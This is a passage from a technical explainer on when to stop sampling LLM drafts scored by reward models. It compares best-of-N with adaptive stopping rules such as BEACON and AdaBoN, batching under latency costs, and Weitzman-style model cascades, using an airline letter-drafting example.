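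The confidence margins can make the program stop too early. With δ = 0.1 (90% confidence), the margin after 20 draws is 0.59, and the low estimate puts κ at only 1.49. The best of 20 draws averages 1.87, so its acceptance rate is usually already 1. No threshold can be higher than 1, so the program stops regardless of the cost per draw. If the exponential curve fits perfectly, this happens by the 20th draw in about 19 out of 20 searches. An implementation should either set δ close to 1 to shrink the margin or calculate κ from the high estimate, as Kalayci and colleagues do when they aim for a target acceptance rate.

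Their limit on the loss from not knowing the distribution applies to any rule that stops when the best draw reaches an upper bound on the true threshold τ. If that bound is never more than w(n) too high after n draws, the average loss is at most the sum, over all n, of

w(n) × P(V > τ) × P(τ ≤ best of the first n − 1 draws ≤ τ + w(n))

The last factor is the chance that the fully informed rule would have stopped while the cautious one might still be drawing. An unnecessary draw costs c but sometimes produces a better output, so its net loss is at most w(n) × P(V > τ). The total therefore depends on how fast the bound tightens and how often the best draw is just above the threshold.

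For exponential scores, w(n) starts at eight times the threshold. The guarantee also requires c to be below about 37% of the mean score. It doesn't cover the program described above, which fits half of the scores and uses narrower margins, so the evidence for that program comes from experiments.

### The experiments on 1,600 stored pools

Kalayci and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of two public collections, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) to generate responses and two reward models to score them. For each of the 1,600 combinations of prompt, generator and reward model, they collected 960 scored responses and replayed them in 100 random orders.

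The first experiment compared the adaptive program with the best fixed N for each generator, scoring both by acceptance rate minus a penalty for the draws. The adaptive program scored higher in nearly all cases, without anyone having to find the right N.

In the second experiment, best-of-N got as many draws for each prompt as the program had used on average for that prompt. The method that found the higher score won, and a tie counted as half a win. The program won about 50% of the time when budgets were small and over 54% when budgets exceeded 100 draws.

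That advantage is larger than it looks, because even a threshold rule that knew the distribution would win only about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. In 37% of searches, this rule keeps drawing after the fixed batch has ended and finds a better response. In 48%, the two methods return the same response. In the remaining 15%, the threshold rule stops too soon and misses a better response in the fixed batch.

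The third experiment gave the program a target acceptance rate and compared its number of draws with the fixed N that achieved the same actual rate. The program needed 15% to 35% fewer draws for targets of 0.75 and above. The saving grew from about 10% at a target of 0.70 to 30% at 0.90, then shrank as the target approached 1 because searches reached the maximum number of draws.

The last two experiments matched the fixed N separately for each prompt, so they measure the savings from stopping at the right moment within a prompt but leave out the savings from making fewer draws on easy prompts than on hard ones. An airline that uses the same N for every letter could therefore save more than these experiments found.

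Jacobson and colleagues later tested the exponential fit on pools like these, after adding a third reward model. With 15 draws, the fit overstated the best draw's percentile by 1.9 points on average. The best of 15 is typically at about the 94th percentile, so the fit underestimates the remaining improvement by almost a third and makes stopping look better than it is. With 240 draws, the error was only 0.14 points. After they corrected for such biases, the fit was the most accurate of six methods for up to 120 draws.

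The third reward model's scores vary so little that the fit failed at first. Dividing all scores by the typical standard deviation within a prompt fixed this. A sample of 50 prompts with 20 responses each was usually enough to estimate that standard deviation to within about 20%.

### BEACON

The program by Wan and colleagues applies the index policy for bell-shaped scores. It makes three draws, looks up the index in its precomputed table, and keeps drawing until the index is no higher than the cost divided by the predicted spread, or it reaches a limit such as 32 draws. From the fourth draw on, it also filters out very low scores.

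The main experiments set c at 0.1 and compared BEACON with best-of-32. The mathematics results are average accuracies on three sets of competition problems, and the instruction-following results are win rates against GPT-4's answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. The scorer in this table is Nvidia's Nemotron reward model.

| Generator and task | One draw | Best-of-32 | BEACON | BEACON's average draws |
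|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini, mathematics | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini, instructions | 82.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

The pattern was similar with a second reward model, Skywork. BEACON scored 0.6 to 2.5 points below best-of-32 in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Llama on mathematics with Skywork, where BEACON scored a point higher.

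The mathematics test used only 120 problems: 50 from MATH-500, 30 from AIME 2024 and 40 from AMC 2023. Qwen's gap of 1.2 points amounts to one or two problems. Five runs with Llama gave 32.8% for BEACON and 33.4% for best-of-32, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.3 points, so the two are indistinguishable. BEACON's small deficit is more believable on the instruction prompts, because there were far more of them and the deficit appeared in all six comparisons.

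Wan and colleagues also report net values, which are harder to use. For Llama on mathematics, they give a net value of 1.12, but an average reward of 3.25 minus 15.8 draws at 0.1 each is 1.67.

They recommend 0.1 as the default cost, partly based on the sweep below. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the additional draws divided by the additional accuracy, both compared with the row above.

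| Cost per draw | Accuracy | Average draws | Extra draws per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.8% | 4.1 | – |
| 0.30 | 50.1% | 5.9 | 78 |
| 0.20 | 51.8% | 8.2 | 135 |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 12.8 | 418 |
| 0.05 | 53.4% | 18.6 | 1,160 |
| 0.01 | 54.2% | 28.4 | 1,225 |

In their table, the net value is highest at a cost of 0.10 per draw. The net value of a well-chosen rule can only fall as the cost per draw rises, so they probably subtracted the same cost, about 0.1 per draw, in every row. If so, the rule designed for 0.1 would necessarily have the highest net value.

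The last column is a better guide. If a draw costs $0.002, lowering c from 0.30 to 0.20 costs $0.27 per additional correct answer, and lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 costs $2.32. Those prices are rough because the accuracy differences in the bottom rows are under a point, but an airline can still compare them with the value of a correct answer.

### When three bad drafts look like the whole distribution

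BEACON stopped sampling early on about a quarter of the AIME problems because all the reward model's scores were low. Wan and colleagues found that in 2% of cases it stopped too soon because the reward model had underrated a potentially correct answer.

Assuming that scores follow a single bell curve can cause the same mistake even when the reward model is right. In scores pooled across problems, correct and incorrect answers each followed a rough bell curve, with a higher average for the correct ones. A problem that the generator solves occasionally may therefore have two separate clusters of scores. Suppose the first three drafts are wrong and score −2.1, −2.0 and −1.9. Under a single bell curve, the expected improvement from a fourth draft is about 0.05. If BEACON requires an expected improvement of at least 0.1 to continue, it stops, although a correct draft might score 1.0.

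A mixture of distributions can represent the second cluster before any draft falls in it. Suppose past problems show that half are unsolvable for the generator and that each draft has a 20% chance of solving any of the others. Three wrong drafts reduce the chance that this problem is solvable from 50% to 34%. The next draft then has a 6.8% chance of gaining about 3 points, so it is worth 0.20 points. Looking one draft ahead, the airline should continue until it has eight wrong drafts. On solvable problems, allowing eight drafts finds a correct answer 83% of the time, compared with 49% for three.

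LAND, which Oostermeijer and Jones presented at the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation, is a similar method. According to Jacobson and colleagues, it learns a mixture of score distributions from a set of calibration prompts, then stops sampling once one more response is expected to add less than a threshold amount. It sets that threshold so that the average number of responses meets a target.

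This way of setting the cost suits an operator with a fixed budget. If a trial value of c leads to nine draws per prompt and the budget allows six, the operator raises c and tries again. The same c applies to every prompt, so draws go where they are likely to add most. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) also divides a fixed budget, but across a whole batch of prompts and in two rounds. A mixture depends on its calibration prompts, however, so one fitted to baggage enquiries could be badly wrong for legal complaints.

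### Why the headline savings cannot be compared

Kalayci and colleagues report savings of 15% to 35%, and Wan and colleagues report up to 80% for BEACON. Savings depend heavily on what a method is compared with, so these figures don't show that BEACON is better. In the compensation letter example, with a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the ideal rule makes five draws on average and sends a draft with an average score of 0.90.

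| Compared with | Average score of the fixed batch | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, an arbitrary N | 0.970 | 84% |
| Best-of-9, equal quality | 0.900 | 44% |
| Best-of-6, the N with the highest net value | 0.857 | 17% |

All three rows use the same rule. It saves the most draws when compared with best-of-32 and the fewest when compared with best-of-6, and the quality of the letter it selects falls between theirs, with best-of-32's the better of the two. Its net value is 0.80, which is 0.47 higher than best-of-32's but only 0.06 higher than best-of-6's.

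BEACON's headline figures resemble the top row, since they compare BEACON, at slightly lower quality, with 32 draws. If quality means percentile within the prompt, no rule that averages 6.5 draws can do better than best-of-12. BEACON's real saving on Qwen's mathematics problems therefore depends on how accurate best-of-12 would have been. If best-of-12 also reached 54% accuracy, the saving was 46%, not 80%. Wan and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, adjusting c until BEACON averaged the same number of draws as a fixed-N baseline, and BEACON still had higher accuracy and reward.

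How good early stopping looks also depends on the measure of quality. It looks best when the measure has an upper limit, as accuracy on mathematics and the acceptance rate do. Raw scores may not have one.

The savings are also summarized differently, since Kalayci and colleagues calculate a saving for each prompt and report the median, whereas BEACON's figure comes from the average number of draws over all prompts. A service pays for the total number of draws, and a few long searches can account for much of that total.

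### A fair test

To test a rule on its own traffic, the airline should collect a pool of scored drafts for each of a few hundred past letters. It can then replay the pools in random order to see what any rule would have done, without generating new drafts. A pool of 960 drafts for each of 100 letters costs $192 at $0.002 per draft. The airline should test every rule on the same random orders, so that none gets luckier draws. It should also store the scores at full precision, because Jacobson and colleagues found that rounding had left only 6% to 40% of the values in their pools distinct.

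The baseline needs no simulation. If the M scores in a pool, from lowest to highest, are s₁ to s_M, the average result of best-of-N is

the sum, from k = N to M, of s_k × C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score s_k is the best of the batch when the other N − 1 draws all come from the k − 1 scores below it. With a pool of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average best-of-2 score is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.9)/6, or 0.73. Calculating this for every N gives a curve of quality against number of draws.

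Running the adaptive rule with many values of c gives a second curve. The saving at a given quality is the horizontal distance between the two curves, divided by the fixed N. The airline should choose c, the prior and the best fixed N using half of the letters, then measure results on the other half. Otherwise the rule with the most settings has an unfair advantage.

Replaying a version of the rule that knows each pool's full distribution is also useful. If this informed version saves much more than the ordinary one, better estimates of the distribution could increase the savings. If it hardly beats the fixed N, tuning the rule will not help.

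Results should also be broken down by difficulty. Suppose 80% of the letters are easy and the rule loses nothing on them, but accuracy on the rest falls from 30% to 24%. The overall loss is only 1.2 points, the same as Qwen's in the mathematics test, but the rule loses one in five of the hard cases that a fixed batch would have solved. The airline can group letters by the share of correct drafts in each full pool, or by the spread of scores if it has no checker. Grouping them by when the rule stopped would be circular, because the rule being tested would then define difficulty.

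Replaying 100 letters a thousand times averages out the randomness of the draws but still tests only 100 letters, so the margin of error should come from resampling the letters. Without pools, small differences are very hard to detect. If two rules are each run once per problem and exactly one of them succeeds on 10% of the problems, it takes about 2,800 problems to distinguish a difference of 1.2 percentage points from chance.

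### Signs of a badly set rule

Most faults appear in a log of how many draws each request took and what they scored.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every search ends at the minimum number of draws | c is too high for the units of the score, or a wide margin makes κ too low | Rescale the scores, lower c, or set δ closer to 1 |
| Many searches run to the draw limit | c is too low, or the rule fits a bell curve to scores that have a maximum | Raise c, or use a distribution with an upper limit |
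| Searches end early on requests where later drafts often succeed | The scores form two clusters | Use a mixture, or make more starting draws |
| One terrible draft leads to a long search | Low scores inflate the predicted spread | Fit only the upper half, or filter the starting draws too |
| The average number of draws drifts away from its target | The requests or the generator have changed | Recalibrate the prior and c |
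| A tuned fixed N does just as well | Searches are too short to learn from | Start from a prior based on past requests, or keep the fixed N |

The case in the last row is common when draws are expensive. If the best fixed N is four, BEACON makes three draws before its first decision, so it can save at most one.

Another warning sign is that the number of samples barely differs between questions. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a system that used a process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution. The system estimated how likely one sample was to succeed on each question, then allotted enough samples to reach a target chance of success. With a target of 90%, a question with an estimated 50% chance needs four samples and one with a 10% chance needs 22. But the raw ratings were nearly all in the same narrow range, so they didn't help decide which questions needed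 more samples. After calibration, the number of samples per question covered much more of the available range, and accuracy rose smoothly as the operator allowed more samples.

The most direct check is to compare predicted improvements with actual ones. During a replay, the airline can record the expected improvement at every decision, then take the next draft from the pool even if the rule would have stopped. If the predictions are about four times too high at every level, multiplying c by four compensates. If they are accurate for most letters but far too low after a run of bad drafts, the rule needs a different distribution, because changing c won't fix this.

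## Drawing in batches when waiting is costly

With a threshold of 0.90, the airline makes ten drafts on average for a baggage enquiry. If each draft takes ten seconds and the program scores it before starting the next, customers wait 100 seconds on average, and about one in ten waits longer than 220 seconds. Generating the drafts together can avoid most of that wait.

Economists had already studied this choice for shoppers and job seekers. Harrison and Morgan (1990), in *Search Intensity in Experiments*, distinguished three kinds of searcher: one collects a single sample of a chosen size, another collects offers one at a time, and the third decides after each sample whether to take another and how large to make it. Morgan and Manning (1985), in *Optimal Search*, proved general results for the third kind, which is the most flexible, including conditions under which the two simpler strategies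 are best.

### What a batch adds

Suppose the best draft so far is at percentile u, and the airline orders N more at once. All N fall below a level x with probability x^N, so the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − x^N. Adding up this chance over every level from u to 1 gives the expected improvement:

EI(u, N) = N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

The first term is the average value of the best draft in a batch of N. Subtracting u counts a batch that falls short of the current best as a loss, and the last term removes those losses because the airline can still send the earlier draft.

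At u = 0.90, a batch of ten drafts adds 0.038 on average. The batch is worth drawing if each draft costs 0.003, for a total of 0.030, but not if each costs 0.005, for a total of 0.050. A single draft would break even at 0.005, but later drafts in a batch add less, and the tenth adds only 0.0028. Ten drafts are therefore too many even at 0.003 per draft, where the best batch size is eight.

### A fixed cost for every batch

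Dughmi and colleagues add a setup cost for each batch, which can represent the customer's wait. If the wait costs w and each draft costs c, a batch of N has its own threshold σ, which solves

EI(σ, N) = w + c·N

They prove that when draws can be repeated without limit, the best policy is to keep ordering the batch with the highest threshold until a draft exceeds that threshold. The ceiling argument for single draws also applies to batches. Each batch's expected excess over the highest threshold is at most its cost, so no sequence of batches can net more than that threshold on average.

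Suppose each draft costs 0.005 and the wait for each batch costs 0.02, whatever its size.

| Drafts per batch | Threshold, also the net value | Average batches | Average drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.776 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.821 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 0.856 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 0.845 | 1.1 | 17.1 |

Batches of eight are best. They use more than twice as many drafts as the one-at-a-time rule but require fewer than a third as many rounds of waiting.

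Even if the airline isn't sure that waiting matters, it loses little by ordering drafts in small batches. With no penalty for waiting, ordering drafts in fours nets 0.895, compared with 0.900 for ordering them one at a time, and takes 2.8 rounds on average instead of ten.

Batching helps more when success is rare. Jacobson and colleagues note that the percentile formula doesn't apply to pass/fail scores, but the threshold can be calculated directly. If one draft in fifty passes, a batch of N contains a pass with probability 1 − 0.98^N, and its threshold is 1 minus the batch's cost divided by that probability. At the same costs as in the table, the threshold is −0.25 for single drafts, so the task isn't worth starting that way, but batches of 19 raise it to 0.64.

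### Options that can be tried only once

The problem becomes much harder when each option can be tried only once. Suppose a rebooking agent can ask each of three partner airlines for one offer, at most two at a time. Every round of requests costs 10, and offers stay open. The values and costs come from an example by Dughmi and colleagues.

| Airline | Offer | Cost of asking | Threshold on its own, ignoring the round |
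|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 1 | 90 |
| D | 100 for certain | 91 | 9 |
| B | 9 for certain | 1 | 8 |

The shortcut of sorting the airlines by threshold and merging neighbours into batches can miss a profitable batch. Here D ranks between A and B, so the shortcut pairs A with D or D with B, and either pair loses 2 on average. Asking any airline alone also loses money. But asking A and B together gives an average best offer of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 9 = 18.1, because B is a fallback when A offers nothing. Asking both costs 12, so the average net gain is 6.1.

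Dughmi and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard for any fixed batch limit of three or more, so a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. If the limit can grow with the number of options, even deciding whether any policy nets more than zero is NP-hard. The second result also covers repeatable draws when a batch can mix many kinds of option. An airline sampling one model with one prompt avoids the difficulty because it only has to compare batch sizes.

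Early results can also change which one-time options should go in the same batch. For example, a sure but modest offer is worth requesting alongside a risky one only if the agent doesn't already hold something similar. Dughmi and colleagues show that batches fixed in advance can still achieve at least half the value of the best flexible policy. In their worst reported example, the flexible policy does about 19% better.

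### Two batches and a moving threshold

Jacobson and colleagues limit the search to two batches because they consider further rounds too slow for a service with waiting users. After the first batch, their method calculates the net gain from each permitted size of second batch. If the largest gain is positive, it draws a batch of the corresponding size. Otherwise, it returns the best draft so far.

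Suppose the airline deducts 0.002 for each second of waiting and 0.005 for each draft, and that a batch takes the same time whatever its size. The threshold then depends on how long the second batch is likely to take:

| Expected wait | Order a second batch if the best draft is below |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.872 |
| 10 seconds | 0.856 |
| 30 seconds | 0.808 |

If the best draft is at 0.84, the airline should continue when it expects to wait ten seconds but stop when it expects to wait thirty. The size of the second batch depends on the best draft so far. The airline should order 13 more drafts if the best is at 0.70, but 9 if it is at 0.85.

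In this example, allowing two batches is nearly as good as allowing any number. With a ten-second wait, the best two-batch plan starts with nine drafts and draws a second batch for about one letter in four. It nets 0.854, compared with 0.856 for unlimited batches and 0.844 for a single batch of 13.

The time taken by the first batch helps predict the time taken by the second, because a busy server, a long prompt or long answers can slow both. The method therefore lowers its threshold after a slow first batch. It needs only a clock and records of past waiting times, not access to the server's internal data. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, instead choose a generation method and an amount of computation for each query before generation starts. They also count waiting time, but they use averages measured in advance, so their choice doesn't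 adjust when the server is busy.

However, when the two batches' times were only weakly correlated (0.25 or less), treating the first batch's time as an exact forecast of the second's saved less than ignoring it.

### Correcting the best draft's percentile

The method also has to estimate the best draft's percentile from the first batch. Jacobson and colleagues start with Kalayci and colleagues' exponential fit, which usually overstates that percentile. With 20 drafts in the first batch and 20 proposed for the second, the fit understated the expected improvement by 58% on average.

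Even if the estimate of the best draft's percentile, u, is right on average, using it alone can understate the value of another batch. Suppose the best draft is equally likely to be at the 90th or the 98th percentile. Ten more drafts would add 0.038 in the first case and 0.002 in the second, or 0.020 on average. Putting the average percentile of 0.94 into the formula gives only 0.015. The improvement falls steeply at first and then levels off as u rises, so uncertainty about u makes another batch more valuable.

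Jacobson and colleagues therefore predict a whole distribution for the percentile. If the airline knew only that a draft was the best of n, its percentile would follow a Beta(n, 1) distribution, which has a mean of n/(n + 1). The scores add information, such as how far the best draft is above the second best. From such features, a regression trained on other prompts predicts the mean and variance of the percentile, and these determine the two parameters, a and b, of a Beta distribution. The expected improvement from N more drafts is then

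N/(N + 1) − a/(a + b) + (1/(N + 1)) × the product, from j = 0 to N, of (a + j)/(a + b + j)

With 20 drafts in each batch, the correction reduced the average error from −58% to −3%. It requires a training set of prompts with many scored answers each, but the set doesn't have to match the service exactly. Training on a different language model, reward model and set of prompts increased the typical error by at most a tenth.

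### What the two-batch method saves

Jacobson and colleagues tested the method on stored scores with simulated waiting times. They converted the waiting time into an equivalent number of drafts at a fixed rate, added it to the actual number of drafts, and measured how much the method reduced this total while matching the quality of best-of-40.

When waiting was not penalized, the method saved 10.1%, or 25.0% when the true percentiles were known, out of a possible 48.75%. The other results depend on whether larger batches take longer.

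| Effect of batch size on time | Cost of one second | Saved when ignoring the first batch's time | Saved when using it | Saved when using it and knowing true percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 drafts | −0.3% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Moderate | 10 drafts | −0.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Moderate | 100 drafts | −0.1% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Proportional | 10 drafts | 10.3% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| Proportional | 100 drafts | 9.9% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

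In the first row, a batch takes five seconds on average, so just waiting for a second one costs as much as 50 drafts. Few first batches are bad enough to justify the wait. In the proportional case, the server works through the drafts one at a time, so splitting them into two batches adds no waiting time. The 28.2% saving comes largely from ordering more drafts when the server is fast and fewer when it is slow.

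Jacobson and colleagues expect real servers to fall between the two extremes, where the saving was 2.6%. The saving was small for every combination of language model, reward model and prompt set, ranging from 1.5% to 3.9% at ten drafts per second. The conditions in the table also favoured the method, because the standard deviation of waiting times was twice the mean and the first batch's speed perfectly predicted the second's. The gain from using the clock shrinks when either condition is weaker, and nobody has yet tested the method on a live server. Jacobson and colleagues also point out that the method can give two customers with the same question answers of different quality because one wrote at a busier time.

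### Sharing a budget across many requests

An airline answering a backlog of emails overnight has a different problem. Nobody is waiting for any particular reply, but the computing budget may be fixed. Raman, Asi and Kale (2026), in *AdaBoN*, a method first published as ABoN, divide such a budget in two rounds. With five prompts and 120 drafts per prompt, the method works as follows:

1. It makes 90 drafts for each prompt, which uses three quarters of the budget.
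2. It estimates each prompt's score distribution by placing a small bell curve on every observed score and adding the curves together.
3. It assigns the remaining 150 drafts one at a time, each to the prompt where another draft is expected to raise the best score most.
4. It generates all 150 together.

Assigning drafts one at a time gives the best split if the estimated distributions are right, because each extra draft for a prompt adds less than the one before.

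Suppose one task succeeds on 95% of attempts and another on 5%, with 50 attempts to share. Splitting the attempts equally solves 1.72 tasks on average. Making ten attempts at each task, then giving the other 30 to whichever is still unsolved, raises the average to 1.87. The easy task is almost always solved within ten attempts, so the hard one can get 40 attempts instead of 25.

The gains on real prompts were smaller. Raman and colleagues tested 12 combinations of language model and reward model on 50 groups of five prompts from AlpacaEval. For each group, they compared AdaBoN's total of the best scores with the total from an equal split, counting ties as half a win. AdaBoN won 54% to 62% of the time on the median group, depending on the combination. Its advantage grew with the number of prompts per group. For some combinations, the average win rate was as much as 15 percentage points higher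 with groups of 20 than with groups of three.

With the Qwen language model and the ArmoRM reward model, however, AdaBoN beat the equal split on only 38% of groups from a set of safety prompts. Most of that pair's score distributions had a long tail of low scores, and Raman and colleagues argue that an equal split is close to optimal for such distributions. Giving more drafts to prompts with more varied scores also beat an equal split only 48% to 50% of the time. A wide spread can come from unusually bad drafts, which don't make a better one more likely.

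Raman and colleagues also report that AdaBoN competes with equal splits of a 20% larger budget. They base this on a "survival time" of 148 to 153 drafts per prompt, compared with the 120 AdaBoN used. Part of that difference comes from the measure itself, which adds up the chances of matching each fixed number of drafts from 1 to 240. For a single prompt, ordinary best-of-120 would score about 132, because it sometimes matches a much larger batch by luck.

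AdaBoN saves nothing on a single request because it always uses its whole budget. With only one prompt, all the remaining drafts go to that prompt regardless of the first round's results, so the method is equivalent to ordinary best-of-N with an extra round of waiting. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suitable for single prompts.

### Choosing single draws, two batches or one

The airline should first time a batch of one draft and a batch of eight under normal load. If eight take about eight times as long, batching saves no time, and the time per draft should be included in c. If eight take about as long as one, the airline should work out how many drafts a round of waiting is worth. For example, a ten-second wait valued at 0.02 is worth four drafts at 0.005 each.

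The table assumes that each draft costs 0.005, scores are percentiles, and a batch takes the same time whatever its size.

| Cost of waiting for one batch | What to do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 7% of a draft | Draw one at a time |
| Up to about 20 drafts | Use two batches, or repeat a small batch if more rounds are acceptable |
| More than about 20 drafts | Order one batch of 13 |

The boundary at 20 drafts isn't sharp. When waiting costs as much as 20 drafts, only about 4% of letters get a second batch after a well-planned first one. At 50 drafts, the figure is about 0.2%, so the extra software is hardly worth maintaining. The best size for a single batch doesn't depend on the cost of waiting, because the customer waits once whatever the size.

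These boundaries also assume that the airline knows each draft's percentile. If it has no scored drafts from past letters to correct its estimates, it has less reason to draw a second batch, and a single batch is a reasonable default for live chat. For overnight email, the airline can draw drafts one at a time with the same c for every letter, or use AdaBoN if it must keep to a fixed total and wants to finish in two rounds.

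## Choosing among generators and deciding whether to revise

So far the airline has sampled one model with one prompt. It may have access to a second model that costs more and succeeds more often, and it can ask either model to revise a draft instead of writing a new one.

### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman computes a separate threshold for each source, using the same equation as for a single source. The searcher tries sources from the highest threshold to the lowest, and stops when the best result so far beats the threshold of every untried source. Each threshold depends only on that source's cost and scores, so adding a third model leaves the first two thresholds unchanged.

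Suppose the airline needs a short program that applies a fare rule, and a reliable test suite checks each attempt. A program that passes is worth 1. A cheap model passes 30% of the time and costs 0.02 per attempt, while a strong one passes 80% of the time and costs 0.10. With the pass/fail formula, 1 − c/p, the cheap model's threshold is 0.933 and the strong model's is 0.875. The cheap model has the higher threshold, so the airline tries it first, even though most of its attempts fail.

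If each model gets one attempt, starting with the cheap one nets 0.770 on average and starting with the strong one nets 0.756. If the airline can make only one attempt, it should use the strong model, which nets 0.70, while the cheap one nets 0.28. The thresholds give the best order for trying the models, which can differ from their ranking by value when each is used alone.

Weitzman illustrates this with a firm considering two research projects. One costs 15 and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The other costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, the first project is worth 55.5 on its own and the second 19.7. Yet the firm should start with the second, because a saving of 240 would make the first unnecessary. That order is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the reverse.

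If attempts are independent and the airline can repeat them, it never uses the strong model. A failure leaves the cheap model's threshold at 0.933, so the airline keeps using the cheap model until an attempt passes. This takes 3.3 attempts on average and nets 0.933, compared with 0.875 for using only the strong model.

### Why the order is optimal

Singla proves the rule by extending the fair-cap argument to several sources. A score's *capped value* is the score or its source's threshold, whichever is lower. Any excess over the threshold is the *bonus*, which on average equals the cost of an attempt. The airline decides whether to make an attempt before seeing its score, so subtracting each attempt's bonus instead of its cost doesn't change the average net result.

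After this replacement, a policy's net result is the capped value of the attempt it accepts, minus the bonuses of any attempts it made and rejected. So no policy can net more on average than the highest capped value among all the sources.

Weitzman's rule achieves this maximum. It never rejects a bonus, because a score above its own source's threshold also beats the lower thresholds of the remaining sources, so the search ends. The accepted attempt also has the highest capped value, because the thresholds of the untried sources and the scores of the rejected attempts are too low to beat it.

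In the example with one attempt per model, the highest capped value is 0.933 if the cheap model passes and 0.875 if only the strong one does. The average is 0.3 × 0.933 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.77, which matches the direct calculation.

### When a failure reveals a hard task

If the cheap model fails a task once, it is likely to fail it again. Suppose half of the fare rules are too complicated for the cheap model to ever get right, and it passes 60% of the time on the rest. Its overall pass rate is still 30%, but each failure on a rule makes it more likely that the rule is one of the complicated ones.

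| Failures so far | Chance that the cheap model can do the task | Chance that its next attempt passes | Its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.933 |
| 1 | 29% | 17% | 0.883 |
| 2 | 14% | 8% | 0.758 |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 0.446 |

If the strong model passes 80% of the time on both kinds of rule, its threshold stays at 0.875. The airline should therefore try the cheap model twice and then switch. This nets 0.894, slightly more than the 0.875 from using only the strong model. An airline that assumed the attempts were independent would keep using the cheap model and never finish half of its tasks.

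The strong model may also do worse on the complicated rules. If it passes 95% of the time on simple rules and 65% on complicated ones, two failures by the cheap model lower the strong model's expected pass rate from 80% to 69%. The strong model's threshold then falls to 0.855, well above the cheap model's 0.758, so the airline should still switch.

With this kind of correlation, following the order of the thresholds no longer guarantees the best policy. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) explains that the searcher has to balance finding a good option quickly against learning about the untried ones. A poor option may be worth trying first because its result helps predict the others. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) proves that no efficient method that learns from samples can guarantee a result close to that of the best fully adaptive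 strategy. But weaker guarantees are possible. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) shows that Weitzman's rule still gives an approximate solution, with better guarantees than earlier methods, and that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the number of boxes.

### Learning each model's threshold

A *cascade* tries several models in turn and stops when an output is good enough. Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading*, give an example where this beats choosing one model in advance. One model always succeeds and costs 0.50, and another succeeds 10% of the time and costs 0.01. If a success is worth 1, the best single choice nets 0.50, but trying the cheaper model first, then the reliable one if needed, nets 0.54.

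Their method learns the thresholds directly, without estimating each model's full score distribution. It predicts a model's threshold from features of the request, such as its topic or length. A threshold is right when the average amount by which the model's outputs exceed it equals the cost of a call. If past outputs exceeded the predicted thresholds by more than this on average, the method raises its predictions. It also adds a margin for uncertainty. This margin is large for models it has rarely called on similar requests, so it keeps testing those models until it has enough evidence.

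Under the proof's assumptions, the guaranteed limit on the total loss from not knowing the thresholds grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests. Quadrupling the number of requests therefore roughly doubles this limit and halves the limit on the average loss per request.

Belloni and colleagues used simulations with three models and 30,000 requests to compare the method with a version of FrugalGPT, an earlier cascade that uses one order and one set of cut-offs for all requests. When the same order was best for every request, FrugalGPT did about as well with 1,000 calibration requests but much worse with fewer. When the best order varied between requests, it was substantially worse even with 1,000. Methods that chose a single model in advance weren't competitive.

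These simulations used random vectors instead of text. The method also assumes that the models' outputs are independent once the request's features are known. A fare rule whose difficulty the features don't capture would break that assumption. The method calls each model at most once per request, so it can't be used to decide when to stop sampling repeatedly from the cheap one.

### Sending a draft without scoring it

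In Weitzman's model, the searcher must open a box before taking its contents. But the airline can send a draft without scoring it first. Doval (2014), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studies a searcher who can take a box without opening it.

Each uninspected option then has a second cut-off besides its reservation value. This *backup value*, b, is the level below which the searcher should take the option uninspected. It solves

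E[ max(b − V, 0) ] = k

where k is the cost of inspection. The left side is the average loss that inspection prevents by revealing that the option is worse than the alternative.

Suppose the airline has an unscored draft whose score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and scoring it costs 0.02. The backup value is √(2 × 0.02), or 0.20, and the reservation value is 0.80. The airline should send the draft unscored if the alternative is worth less than 0.20, and use the alternative if it is worth more than 0.80. In between, it should score the draft and choose the better of the two. Passing the letter to staff is worth 0.40, so the airline should score the draft, which yields an average of 0.56 after the scoring cost, compared with 0.50 for sending it unscored. If scoring requires a careful review that costs 0.10, the backup value rises to 0.45 and the airline should send the draft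 unreviewed. If scoring costs more than 0.125, it is never worthwhile, whatever the alternative is worth.

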